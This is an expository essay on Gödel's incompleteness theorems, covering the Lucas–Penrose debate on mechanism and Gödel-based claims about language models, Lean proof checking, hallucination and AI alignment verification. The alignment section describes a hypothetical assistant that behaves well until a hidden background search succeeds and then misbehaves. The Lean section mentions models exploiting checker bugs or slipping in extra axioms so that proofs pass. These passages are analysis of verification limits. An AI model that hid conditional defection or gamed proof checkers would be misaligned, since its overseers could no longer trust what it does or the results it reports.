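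Charlesworth leaves open which of the two statements is true of people. If someone's reasoning depended on genuine randomness in the brain, perhaps no program could reproduce that person's answers. But the theorem treats Alice's first answer to each question as fixed, and she can read only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so a program could in principle store all her answers in a table. The question about S′ would then contain the whole table, and she would never finish reading it. An actual person would unsurprisingly miss such a question, so the theorem is more informative about an idealised reasoner with unlimited time.

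Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, draws the stronger conclusion that human cognition can never fully comprehend itself. The argument uses a criterion from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people don't really understand something until they can express it as an algorithm. If no program reproduces human answers, nobody can understand human cognition in this sense. If some program S does reproduce them, people have a "blind spot" about S′, and Charlesworth takes this to mean that they can't fully master S.

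This sets a very high standard for full understanding. We can write NeverHalts in a few lines and explain every step it takes, so by ordinary standards we understand it completely, yet nobody can work out its final answer about every machine. People might have the same understanding of a program that simulated them, even if they could not answer every question about what it does.

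## Judging the argument that minds surpass machines

The best-known philosophical use of Gödel's theorems is an argument against *mechanism*, the thesis that the human mind, or at least its mathematical ability, is equivalent to some machine. Lucas argued in 1961 that the theorems prove mechanism false. The table sets out the steps of his argument and what each depends on.

| Step | What it depends on |
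|---|---|
| 1. Suppose that a machine M is a complete model of a mathematician's mind. | Nothing yet, since Lucas assumes this in order to refute it |
| 2. The sentences that M can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system F. | M corresponds to a formal system |
| 3. F contains arithmetic. | People can do arithmetic, so M can too |
| 4. F has a Gödel sentence G, which is true but which M cannot produce as true. | F is consistent |
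| 5. The mathematician can see that G is true. | She knows that F is consistent |
| 6. M is therefore not a complete model of her mind, and the same goes for any other machine. | She could do this for every machine |

Lucas bases step 2 on his method of turning a machine's record into a proof. That method gives the wrong system, but we can grant him the repaired version, in which F contains the sentences M asserts and everything that follows from them.

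Most critics have attacked step 5. Lucas defends it by saying that "any rational being could follow Gödel's argument". But Gödel's argument shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F proves that conditional, so M can derive it too. To conclude that G itself is true, which M cannot do, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Putnam made this objection in 1960 to Ernest Nagel and James Newman's earlier version of the argument.

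### Turing's answer

Turing had already discussed this kind of argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he called it the "mathematical objection". He accepted that every machine fails on some questions, but noted that people often give wrong answers too. Someone who finds a question that a machine fails on has won a "petty triumph" over that machine only, because another machine could answer the question and nobody can beat all machines at once.

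Lucas replies that he is asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better. He describes the dispute as a game in which the mechanist first presents a particular machine, and Lucas then looks for something that the machine can't do but a mind can. He doesn't need one sentence that works against every machine, because each machine can have its own weakness. Similarly, every number has a larger one, although no number is larger than all the others.

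Lucas's reply is a good answer to the remark about petty triumphs. If a person could beat each machine, no machine would be equivalent to that person, however trivial the victories were. The reply does less to answer Turing's point that people make mistakes. Lucas has to win every round of the game, including those against machines whose systems nobody understands. If he asserts the Gödel sentence of a system that turns out to be inconsistent, his assertion is false, because an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence.

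### Knowing that a system is consistent

Textbooks usually explain Gödel's theorems with a familiar system such as PA. Raatikainen suspects this has misled people, because we can reasonably say we know PA's axioms are true. We have a weaker case for saying this about ZFC and stronger set theories. Given a long list of unfamiliar axioms, we might have no idea whether they were consistent.

Koellner gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. Let R be the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Georg Kreisel showed that R is equivalent to a statement that every number has a certain property that a program can check. If R were false, some number would lack the property, PA could prove that it does, and PA + R would be inconsistent. If R is true, all the axioms of PA + R are true, and the system is consistent. So finding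 out whether PA + R is consistent amounts to finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

When Koellner wrote this in 2018, nobody knew the answer, and following Gödel's reasoning would not have revealed it. His general point doesn't depend on the example. Anyone who could tell whether any given formal system is consistent could also tell whether any given machine ever halts, which no program can do. Assuming that people can do this therefore assumes that they are not machines, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

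*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) restates a more direct problem that the logician Stanisław Krajewski found. Suppose Lucas plays his game by a fixed recipe. The recipe takes the text of a machine and returns a sentence that the machine's theory, if consistent, doesn't prove.

1. A program can list all the sentences that the recipe ever returns, together with everything that follows from them. Call this program k.
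2. Suppose that these sentences are consistent. Then k lists a consistent theory, so when Lucas applies the recipe to k, he gets a sentence that k never lists.
3. But k lists every sentence that the recipe returns, including this one.

This is a contradiction, so the sentences the recipe returns are inconsistent with each other. The recipe goes wrong because it also returns sentences for some inconsistent machines. Lucas would like to exclude those machines, but no program can identify exactly the machines whose theories are consistent. If he follows a recipe, he will either contradict himself or have no answer to some consistent machine. He can avoid both only with a method that no program can follow, and he hasn't shown that he has one.

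Lucas also says that "the mind always has the last word", because it can find a new Gödel sentence each time the mechanist improves the machine. Cheng points out that a system's consistency isn't enough to guarantee that such sentences can be added repeatedly without contradiction. Let T be PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, then by the second theorem T is consistent too. But T implies that PA is inconsistent, and since T contains PA, it implies that T is inconsistent. Adding the true sentence Con(T) to T therefore produces a contradiction. To keep adding sentences safely, the mathematician has to know something stronger than consistency about the system she starts with, such as that it never falsely implies that a machine halts.

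### Lucas's replies

One of Lucas's answers to the objection about consistency is that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, so a mind can still argue for it informally from outside. Raatikainen replies that these informal arguments may be less certain than a mathematical proof, in which case a mechanist can accept them. If they are as certain as a proof, Lucas has to claim that people have proofs that nobody could ever formalise. That would be a remarkable discovery about mathematics, and Gödel's theorems give no reason to believe it.

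Lucas also says that we can "decide to be consistent" by resolving to withdraw one side of any contradiction we notice. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't reveal contradictions that nobody has noticed. It also concerns our own consistency, while the mathematician needs to know, as Raatikainen stresses, that the particular system F is consistent. Even if she is certain that everything she can prove is true, she can't conclude from this that F is consistent unless she also knows that F proves only things she can prove.

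In a 1996 article that Feferman quotes, Lucas tried to shift the burden to the mechanist. He says that the machine's consistency is established "on the word of the mechanist", since the mechanist is offering the machine as a model of a sane mind. Feferman answers that the mechanist can refuse to give this assurance. Even if the mechanist gives it, the comparison is unfair unless the machine receives it too. A machine that can accept "F is consistent" as a new premise can derive G in one step.

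### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951. He distinguished "objective" mathematics, which consists of all mathematical truths, from "subjective" mathematics, which consists of everything the human mind can demonstrate. Here "the human mind" means an idealised mind with unlimited time and paper.

The first theorem implies that no formal system whose theorems are all true contains all of objective mathematics. Gödel then asked whether a formal system could contain all of subjective mathematics. He argued that nobody can consistently say of a particular system, "I perceive with mathematical certainty that these axioms and rules are correct, and they contain all of mathematics." Anyone who perceives that the axioms and rules are correct also perceives that they are consistent, which the system itself doesn't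 prove.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems don't rule out a system that produces exactly what people can prove. They imply only that people could never be mathematically certain that everything such a system produces is correct. Gödel added that if the mind were such a machine, it would mistake its inability to understand itself for boundlessness.

Gödel therefore concluded only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole numbers that the mind can never solve by any proof. He allowed that both might be true.

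1. Suppose that a machine lists exactly the arithmetical sentences that the mind can prove, and let F be the corresponding formal system.
2. The mind proves only truths, so F is consistent and Con(F) is true.
3. F doesn't prove Con(F), so the mind can't prove it either.
4. The mind can't prove ¬Con(F), because that sentence is false.

Con(F) is then *absolutely undecidable*, meaning that no human proof could ever settle it. Con(PA) is undecidable in PA, but people can prove it by other means.

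The argument assumes that there is a definite set of humanly provable sentences, that this set includes basic arithmetic and everything that follows from its members, and that all its members are true. Feferman notes that a weaker assumption, that the mind is consistent, would be enough to show that some truth is humanly unprovable. Some such assumption is necessary because without it the mind might prove every sentence, true or false. No sentence would then be undecided, and a machine could easily prove the same sentences.

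Gödel believed the first half of the disjunction and rejected the second. He thought human reason could in principle settle every mathematical question. But he didn't think he could prove this, and in the lecture he claimed only the disjunction, as a "mathematically established fact". He told the logician Hao Wang that he still lacked a solution to the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. With that solution, he expected "a clear proof that mind is not machine".

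Most writers accept the disjunction. Avron does not, and considers it a logical mistake to call it mathematically established. Lucas's conclusion implies the disjunction, so anyone who rejects the disjunction must also reject Lucas's conclusion. The four steps are valid, so a critic has to dispute the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that the sentences people can prove form a definite set. Raatikainen points out that mathematical certainty comes in degrees, and if so, there may be no sharp line between what people can prove and what they merely have good reason to believe.

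### A machine that doesn't know which machine it is

Benacerraf accepts Lucas's identification of machines with formal systems, but thinks that people who draw philosophical conclusions from Gödel usually overlook a premise. The theorems refute a combination of two or more views, and deciding which one to give up takes further argument. In this case, the views are that the formal system F captures everything I can prove, and that I can prove F to be consistent. Lucas gives up the first, but Benacerraf points out that we can give up the second instead, so each of us may be a machine without being able to find out which one.

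Koellner examines this possibility in EA_T, a formal theory developed mainly by William Reinhardt. It consists of PA, axioms for truth, and four principles for an operator K, where "KA" means that the idealised mind can know A with mathematical certainty.

- The mind knows every logical truth.
- If the mind knows A and knows that A implies B, it knows B.
- If the mind knows A, then A is true.
- If the mind knows A, it knows that it knows A.

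Koellner assumes that the mind knows all logical truths and all the axioms of the theory. These assumptions favor Lucas, since most logical truths have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner makes them because if even such a powerful mind can't establish Lucas's conclusion, a weaker one has no better chance.

| Claim | Status in EA_T |
|---|---|
| Either no machine produces exactly what the mind can know, or some arithmetical sentence is absolutely undecidable. | Provable (Reinhardt) |
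| Some machine produces exactly what the mind can know. | Not refutable (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine does this. | Not refutable (Timothy Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to do this. | Refutable (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims sound alike but differ. I can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Likewise, EA_T leaves open that the mind knows it is a machine, but rules out its knowing of any particular machine that it is that one. Koellner suggests that people who thought they had refuted mechanism may have had a correct argument against only the last claim.

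So EA_T proves Gödel's disjunction but not its first half. This isn't evidence *for* mechanism, since a claim that a theory can't refute may still be false. Someone might find a convincing new principle about knowledge that refutes mechanism. But EA_T seems to contain every assumption Lucas made, so a successful argument against mechanism would need an assumption beyond his.

### Learning from evidence which machine we are

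The knowledge in EA_T is mathematical certainty, but Gödel noticed that we might learn empirically which machine we are. In a footnote to the 1951 lecture, he imagined that brain science might one day establish with "empirical certainty" that the brain is a Turing machine and explains all mental phenomena. It might also establish exactly how the part that does mathematics works. Kreisel similarly suggested in 1972 that we could have no mathematical proof that a given formal system covers all correct mathematical reasoning, but we might have some other kind of evidence.

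Suppose scientists found such a system, F, and its theorems matched every proof anyone had ever produced. Since we trust our own proofs, we would have good reason to believe F is consistent, and so that its Gödel sentence is true. There would be no contradiction, because F is supposed to contain only what we can *prove*, and we would believe the Gödel sentence as we believe a well-tested law of physics.

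Feferman calls this the mechanist's "empirical defense" and thinks that neither Lucas nor anyone else has an argument that defeats it. The defense shows that Gödel's theorems don't rule out finding a system like F. It isn't evidence that the mind is a machine, and nobody has found such a system.

Gaifman concludes that if a computer simulates all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works, even in principle. This is right if fully grasping the computer includes proving that all its results are true. That standard, like Charlesworth's, requires more than being able to explain each step.

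### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose knew the objections to Lucas when he wrote *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first concludes that mathematicians do not ascertain mathematical truth by using "a knowably sound algorithm". This conclusion is very close to Gödel's claim that nobody can be certain both that a system is correct and that it contains all of mathematics, and a version of it is provable in EA_T. But mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm that they can't know to be sound, or one that sometimes makes mistakes.

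Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, describes the first of these as the natural position for defenders of AI. He says that to rule it out, Penrose would need us to know both that we are sound and that F captures our reasoning. We could then conclude that F is sound. A mechanist can deny that we know F captures our reasoning.

Penrose's second argument is meant to work even if we don't know which system captures our reasoning. It begins with a supposition about an arbitrary formal system F.

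1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures everything I can establish in mathematics.
2. Whatever I can establish is true, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F". On our supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′, which we can call G′, is therefore true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
5. I have now established that if I am F, then G′ is true. F captures everything I can establish, so F proves this conditional.
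6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G′. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.

I only had to reason about what would follow if I were F, so I didn't need to know that F is consistent. Since F was arbitrary, no formal system captures what I can establish.

The weak point is the apparently harmless claim that whatever I can establish is true. Penrose needs to apply it to sentences such as "I am F", which are about what I can establish. Once we allow this, we can derive a contradiction without mentioning machines, using a sentence D that is equivalent to "I cannot establish D".

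1. Suppose that I can establish D. Whatever I can establish is true, so D is true, which means that I can't establish it.
2. This is a contradiction, so I can't establish D.
3. D is equivalent to the sentence I have just proved, so I have established D after all.

Logicians call this the paradox of the knower. Koellner cites results by Gödel, John Myhill, Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason showing that theories of provability easily run into paradoxes of this kind. EA_T avoids the paradox by treating K as an operator, like "not", so no sentence can apply K to its own code number.

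In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that Penrose seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make his premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either block a step of the argument or require assumptions that a mechanist need not accept. Per Lindström, whose 2001 and 2006 critiques Feferman also cites, judged the argument inconclusive too. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory can formalise the argument straightforwardly. Stern constructs a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature that Stern calls pathological.

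A better theory of truth might rescue the argument, as Gödel had hoped, if the paradoxes were its only problem. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this with a consistent theory called DTK. In DTK, truth and provability apply even to sentences that mention them, but some of those sentences count as indeterminate. DTK still proves Gödel's disjunction, but it can neither prove nor refute either half, and Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Stronger principles about what the mind can prove don't change this, and Koellner gives reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either.

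Koellner objects that two steps of Penrose's argument apply rules for truth and knowability to indeterminate sentences. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, reply that both steps are legitimate because we can interpret these sentences as sentences of arithmetic. They still find the argument partly inconclusive. They therefore disagree with Koellner about where the argument fails, but agree that it does not prove that the mind is not a machine.

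### Would a mechanical mind be a formal system?

Gödel, Benacerraf and Koellner all grant that if the mind were a machine, its theorems would form a formal system. Koellner calls the correspondence between machines and formal systems uncontroversial, and everything he proves depends on it. Other critics of Lucas's argument object to this step. If they are right, the argument fails even if people can recognise every consistent system.

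Gaifman and Raatikainen's objection is easy to meet. They are right that a Turing machine has no Gödel sentence until we say how to read its output, but a mechanist who claims that a machine models our arithmetic has to say this anyway. Turing's suggestion that an intelligent machine might make mistakes is more serious. Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025) restates Lucas's argument in a way that makes the difficulty easy to see. Let S be the set of mathematical sentences that I accept, and let S⁺ contain everything that follows from them. If my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, a program can list both sets. The first theorem then gives a true sentence outside S⁺, if S⁺ is consistent. But if I have accepted even one false calculation, S⁺ contains every sentence, as happened with the program that printed "91 is prime".

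According to Feferman, Penrose answers that mathematicians look for the source of their errors and correct them, so we can reasonably treat an idealised mathematician as consistent. But if we allow corrections, an ordinary program can settle on a set of correct final answers that no program can list, as NeverHalts showed. Suppose a mathematician only followed NeverHalts, and we counted only her final answers. No machine could list those answers, so by Gödel's test she would surpass every finite machine, even though she would only be following a few lines of code.

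Lucas and Penrose could reply that they mean only results that a mathematician proves and never has to withdraw. This restores the link with formal systems if the mind is a machine that can recognise such results when it reaches them. But mathematicians sometimes withdraw published proofs, and Gödel's theorems don't settle whether anyone can recognise without fail which results will never have to be withdrawn.

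Kashtan (2020) quotes Shapiro's more sweeping conclusion from 1998 that no plausible version of mechanism proposed so far is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to undermine. The theorems concern infinite sets of sentences, while a mathematician produces only finitely many sentences in a lifetime. To compare the two, we have to imagine what she could produce with unlimited time and no errors, and we can imagine this in more than one way.

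### Feferman's open-ended systems

Feferman proposes a view between those of Lucas and the mechanists. He agrees with the mechanists that a finite number of exact principles may govern all mathematical reasoning. But he denies that these principles have to belong to one formal language, as they do in a formal system.

Feferman's main example is mathematical induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has induction axioms only for formulas in its own language, while mathematicians accept the principle for any property. Feferman says that PA's list of axioms makes sense for studying a theory from outside, but doesn't reflect how mathematicians use induction.

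The earlier proof of Con(PA) from the concept of a true sentence shows the difference. A mathematician who accepts PA and acquires this concept can apply induction to a new property. Let P(n) mean that every formula with a proof in PA of at most n lines is true for all values of its variables. P(0) holds because no proof has zero lines. If P(n) holds, so does P(n + 1), since the last line of a proof with n + 1 lines is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, which are true. So every theorem of PA is true, and PA is consistent. She has used the same principle of induction to prove a sentence that can't be proved in PA.

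Feferman calls a set of principles of this kind an *open-ended schematic system*. His revised version of mechanism is that mathematical thought is "completely constrained by some open-ended schematic formal system". This would be equivalent to the ordinary version if one language could express every mathematical concept, but Feferman thinks no language can. By Tarski's theorem, a language like that of arithmetic or set theory can't define truth for its own sentences, so there is always at least one concept to add. Mathematicians have also kept inventing new concepts since ancient Greece, and some current ones, such as the general notion of a category, don't fit directly into set theory.

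The proposal explains how someone can follow fixed rules and still go beyond any given formal system, but not where the new concepts come from. In the example, the proof needed the concept of truth and axioms about it, which induction did not supply. If a program could generate all the concepts and axioms that mathematicians will ever adopt, its output and the fixed principles would together form one ordinary formal system, and Gödel's theorems would apply to that system if it were consistent. If no program could do this, mathematicians would not be machines in Lucas's sense, even though all their proofs would follow the same finite set of principles. Feferman describes the proposal as rather speculative. The empirical defence protects it from refutation by Gödel's theorems, just as it protects ordinary mechanism.

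## Judging Gödel-based claims about current AI systems

Many recent papers that use Gödel's theorems to argue that AI has limits are about *large language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a long calculation with billions of fixed numbers, called its *weights*. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Another program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can process only a limited length of text at a time, called its *context*.

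### A language model, check by check

A language model fails the first check because it has no axioms or rules of inference. Its tokens form a finite alphabet, and we could ignore every output that isn't a sentence of arithmetic. But the texts it learned from can't serve as axioms, because they contradict one another and the model's output doesn't always agree with them. Its rule for adding a token extends a string rather than deriving a sentence from other sentences, so the model is a formal system only in the wider sense that includes chess and the MIU puzzle.

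A theory can still *describe* the model. Each probability comes from a finite calculation with particular numbers, so Q can prove which token is most probable after a given text. Q has a Gödel sentence, but this doesn't limit the model, which can print that sentence if asked to repeat it.

To get a theory from the model itself, we have to decide which outputs count as assertions.

| What counts as asserted | What we get | Does the first theorem apply to the consequences? |
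|---|---|---|
| Every sentence the model could print | Every sentence that fits in the context, and its negation | No, they are inconsistent |
| Every sentence it calls true when we always take the most probable token | A finite list that depends on how we word the question | Only if they are consistent and include Q |
| Every sentence it calls true with a probability above 99% | Another finite list, also dependent on the wording | Only if they are consistent and include Q |
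| Every sentence for which it supplies a proof that a checker accepts | Some of the theorems of the checker's system | Yes, to the checker's system, if that is consistent and contains Q |

The first row follows from the usual design, which gives every token a nonzero probability. The lists in the next two rows are finite because the context is finite. With 100,000 different tokens and a context of a million tokens, the model can read about 10^5,000,000 different texts. The consequences of any finite list of sentences form a formal system, however long the list is. If the list includes the axioms of Q and one wrong calculation, such as "91 is prime", the system is inconsistent.

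Even without mistakes, Gödel's theorem wouldn't stop a program with a limited context from answering every question it can read. Let S be the set of all true sentences of arithmetic that are at most a million tokens long. S is finite, so some enormous program stores it and answers every question of that length correctly. The consequences of S form a consistent formal system that contains Q, and this system has a true Gödel sentence that it doesn't prove. But that sentence must be longer than a million tokens, because S contains all the shorter truths. (A model that can save notes in files and read them back has no fixed limit of this kind. We would then have to treat the model and its files together as one program, which may also retract what it wrote.)

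### Lean's logic and the programs that check it

The last row of the table describes how mathematicians now use language models to find proofs. They usually check these proofs with Lean, which consists of a language for writing mathematics and a program, the *kernel*, that checks proofs. In Lean every statement is a *type*, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the expression has that type.

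Lean's logic passes the first check because a program can list everything that Lean proves, which is enough by Craig's trick. A proof checker may reach its step limit and stop before deciding whether a proof is valid, but the program can try every expression with higher and higher limits. The logic also passes the second check, since it defines the natural numbers by zero and successor and allows induction.

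The remaining condition is consistency. In *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro, who worked out the theory behind Lean's logic, compares that logic with set theory that has *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that the sets built below one of them satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Let ZFC∞ be ZFC with an extra axiom for each number n, stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. If ZFC∞ is consistent, so is Lean's logic.

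The converse also holds, but two theories can be consistent under the same conditions without proving the same things. For example, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent if and only if ZFC is, yet it proves a falsehood if ZFC is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, therefore proved a closer connection, that Lean and ZFC∞ prove exactly the same sentences about numbers and sets of numbers when we translate them as users of each system normally would. The paper describes ZFC∞ as having "infinitely many" inaccessible cardinals, which has to mean the endless list of axioms above. A single axiom stating that there are infinitely many would prove that the list is consistent, so by the second theorem it would be stronger than the list.

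Lean can therefore prove some things that ZFC can't. ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent, so Lean can prove this too, and from it that the 215-state machine from earlier never halts. But if Lean's logic is consistent, Lean can't prove that a machine searching for a contradiction in that logic never halts.

All of this is about Lean's logic, which a program called the kernel is supposed to implement. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel wrongly accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which everything follows. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the error to a missing check in the kernel and called it "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's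 meta-theory". An older version of an independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. The set of sentences each faulty program would accept was inconsistent, so Gödel's theorem didn't apply to it, though the theorem still applied to Lean's logic.

Lean now comes with a checker, con-leche, that has a proof of its own reliability. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and the proof "under heavy supervision" by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. By the second theorem, some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose that Lean proved, with no assumption, that con-leche never accepts a proof of False. If Lean could also prove that con-leche accepts every correct proof when it has enough time, Lean would prove its own consistency. (A checker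 that rejects everything needs no assumption, but it is useless.)

According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), such checkers became urgent because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that a model asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.

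The communities checked four things: that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the right one, that the files compile, that they prove exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The first needs people, because a checker can't tell whether a string of symbols means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, which is that every zero of a certain function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. For the last check, Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche went through the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds and nanoda in about 28 minutes, while Lean's own kernels take much longer.

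Lean's proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent, even if Lean also proves some false statements. As we saw, if the hypothesis were false, a calculation would refute it, and Lean would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation. The truth of the hypothesis also means that PA with the hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent, which settles Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody could determine.

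Gödel's theorems apply to this proof in one respect. Lean's logic with its standard axioms has a Gödel sentence, and if the logic is consistent, neither Claude nor a mathematician can prove that sentence within it. But Claude, unlike Lean's checker, can guess, make mistakes, argue in English and propose new axioms. Lean allows anyone to declare an axiom, so a model could declare that Lean's logic is consistent and derive the Gödel sentence from that. The file would compile, but the extra axiom would appear in Lean's list of the axioms used. Sutherland checked this list for the Riemann proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms. The check was needed because a file that declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom would also compile.

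A model's assertions therefore include many that no checker has accepted, and some are wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Gödel's theorem also doesn't measure how good a model is at finding proofs. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. Neither proof changed which sentences Lean can prove.

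### Does incompleteness make hallucination unavoidable?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call *hallucination*. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination, argues that Gödel's theorem and the halting problem make it unavoidable. According to the survey, any sufficiently complex system contains statements that are neither provable nor disprovable, and no computational model can answer these correctly by predefined rules.

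The argument fails the first check, since it doesn't say which formal system the model is supposed to be. It would fail even if there were one. A sentence that one system leaves open may be provable in another, and for any particular sentence, either a program that prints "true" or a program that prints "false" is right. Most importantly, incompleteness means that a system can neither prove nor disprove some sentences. That doesn't force a model to hallucinate, because a model that can't settle a question can say that it doesn't know.

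Another version of the argument fails because it confuses two meanings of "incomplete". *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier argument that a model can't verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. Data are incomplete when facts are missing, and adding those facts helps, whereas adding axioms one by one never completes a formal system such as PA, which is incomplete in Gödel's sense. The paper's own impossibility results don't depend on Gödel.

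As we saw earlier, the undecidability of the halting problem shows only that a program that never changes its answers must get some questions about halting wrong or leave them unanswered.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents a sounder argument, which uses a diagonal construction and no formal system.

1. List all the models, and list all the questions.
2. Choose the correct answer to the first question so that it differs from the first model's answer. Choose the correct answer to the second question so that it differs from the answers of the first two models, and so on.
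3. Every model is then wrong about every question from its own place in the list onwards, which is infinitely many questions.

This is valid, but the argument defines the "correct" answers so that the models fail, and they needn't be answers to anything people want to know. It also counts any other answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know." The paper acknowledges that the proof assumes a "ground-truth function" that we can define outside the set of models.

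We can make the questions less arbitrary and the models more realistic. Consider all models of a given design with up to a trillion 16-bit weights. A short program, D, contains its own text and takes a 44-bit input x. In principle, D can run every one of these models on the question "Does D print 1 when given x?" for every possible x. There are about 17.6 trillion such questions, which allow more patterns of yes and no answers than there are models. D finds the first pattern that no model gives, then prints 1 if that pattern's answer for x is yes and 0 if it is no. Every model therefore fails to answer at least one of these short questions correctly. D would take far too long to run in practice, and a model can still avoid a false answer by answering "I don't know".

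A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still be right almost always, for example if those questions are all longer than anyone will ever ask. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same distinction. Experiments are needed to find out how often models hallucinate on the questions people actually ask.

### Can anyone verify that an AI is safe?

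Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Gödel's theorem to the people checking an AI system rather than to the system itself. (*Alignment* means that the system behaves as people intend.) If the checkers work in a consistent formal system F that contains PA, then F is incomplete, so some AI systems are safe even though F can't prove it.

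This argument passes the first two checks, because F is a formal system by assumption. It mostly passes the third, because F is a theory about the AI and the limit applies to what F can prove, though the paper blurs this by stating that a general AI "contains Peano Arithmetic". The argument has a gap, because Gödel's theorem gives an unprovable sentence about numbers, not about safety. We can fill it with an assistant that behaves well while it searches F's proofs in the background for a contradiction, and misbehaves if it ever finds one. If F is consistent, the assistant is safe, but F can't prove that it is.

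The halting problem gives the same result without mentioning F. For any program p, one can build an assistant that runs p in the background and misbehaves if p halts. A method that could decide whether any given assistant is safe could therefore also decide whether any given program halts. Gumbau Mezquita uses the general form of this argument, Rice's theorem. By this theorem, if some programs have a given property of input-output behavior and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

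These results concern methods that must work for every system. Engineers can build only systems whose safety they can prove. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that computational limits count against a general procedure for certifying alignment, but don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita anticipates the reply that real hardware is finite, and accepts that exhaustive search could in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. Gumbau Mezquita's answer relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list the sentences true in all finite structures. It follows that no program can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But a company that runs one system on known machines doesn't need that general certificate. It does face a serious obstacle unrelated to incompleteness, because the search would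 take far too long, as it would for the 10^5,000,000 texts a language model might read.

The paper also considers systems that rewrite themselves. It uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. It then concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, because ruling out a method that works for every self-modifying system doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. Suppose an assistant learns the answer to one new question every day, but passes all its output through a filter that removes a secret password, and never alters the filter. Its behaviour keeps changing, but a short proof by induction shows that it will never print the password.

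### Systems that are accurate, trusted and as good as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, claim that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". People *trust* it if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at *human level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

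In the simplest case, the system A always stops and makes no random choices. The proof uses a program that, like Charlesworth's P′, does the opposite of what A answers about it. Unlike P′, it also halts if A answers "don't know". The program therefore runs forever only if A answers that it halts. An accurate A can't give that answer, because it would be wrong, so the program halts. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove this by the same reasoning, even though A can't say it.

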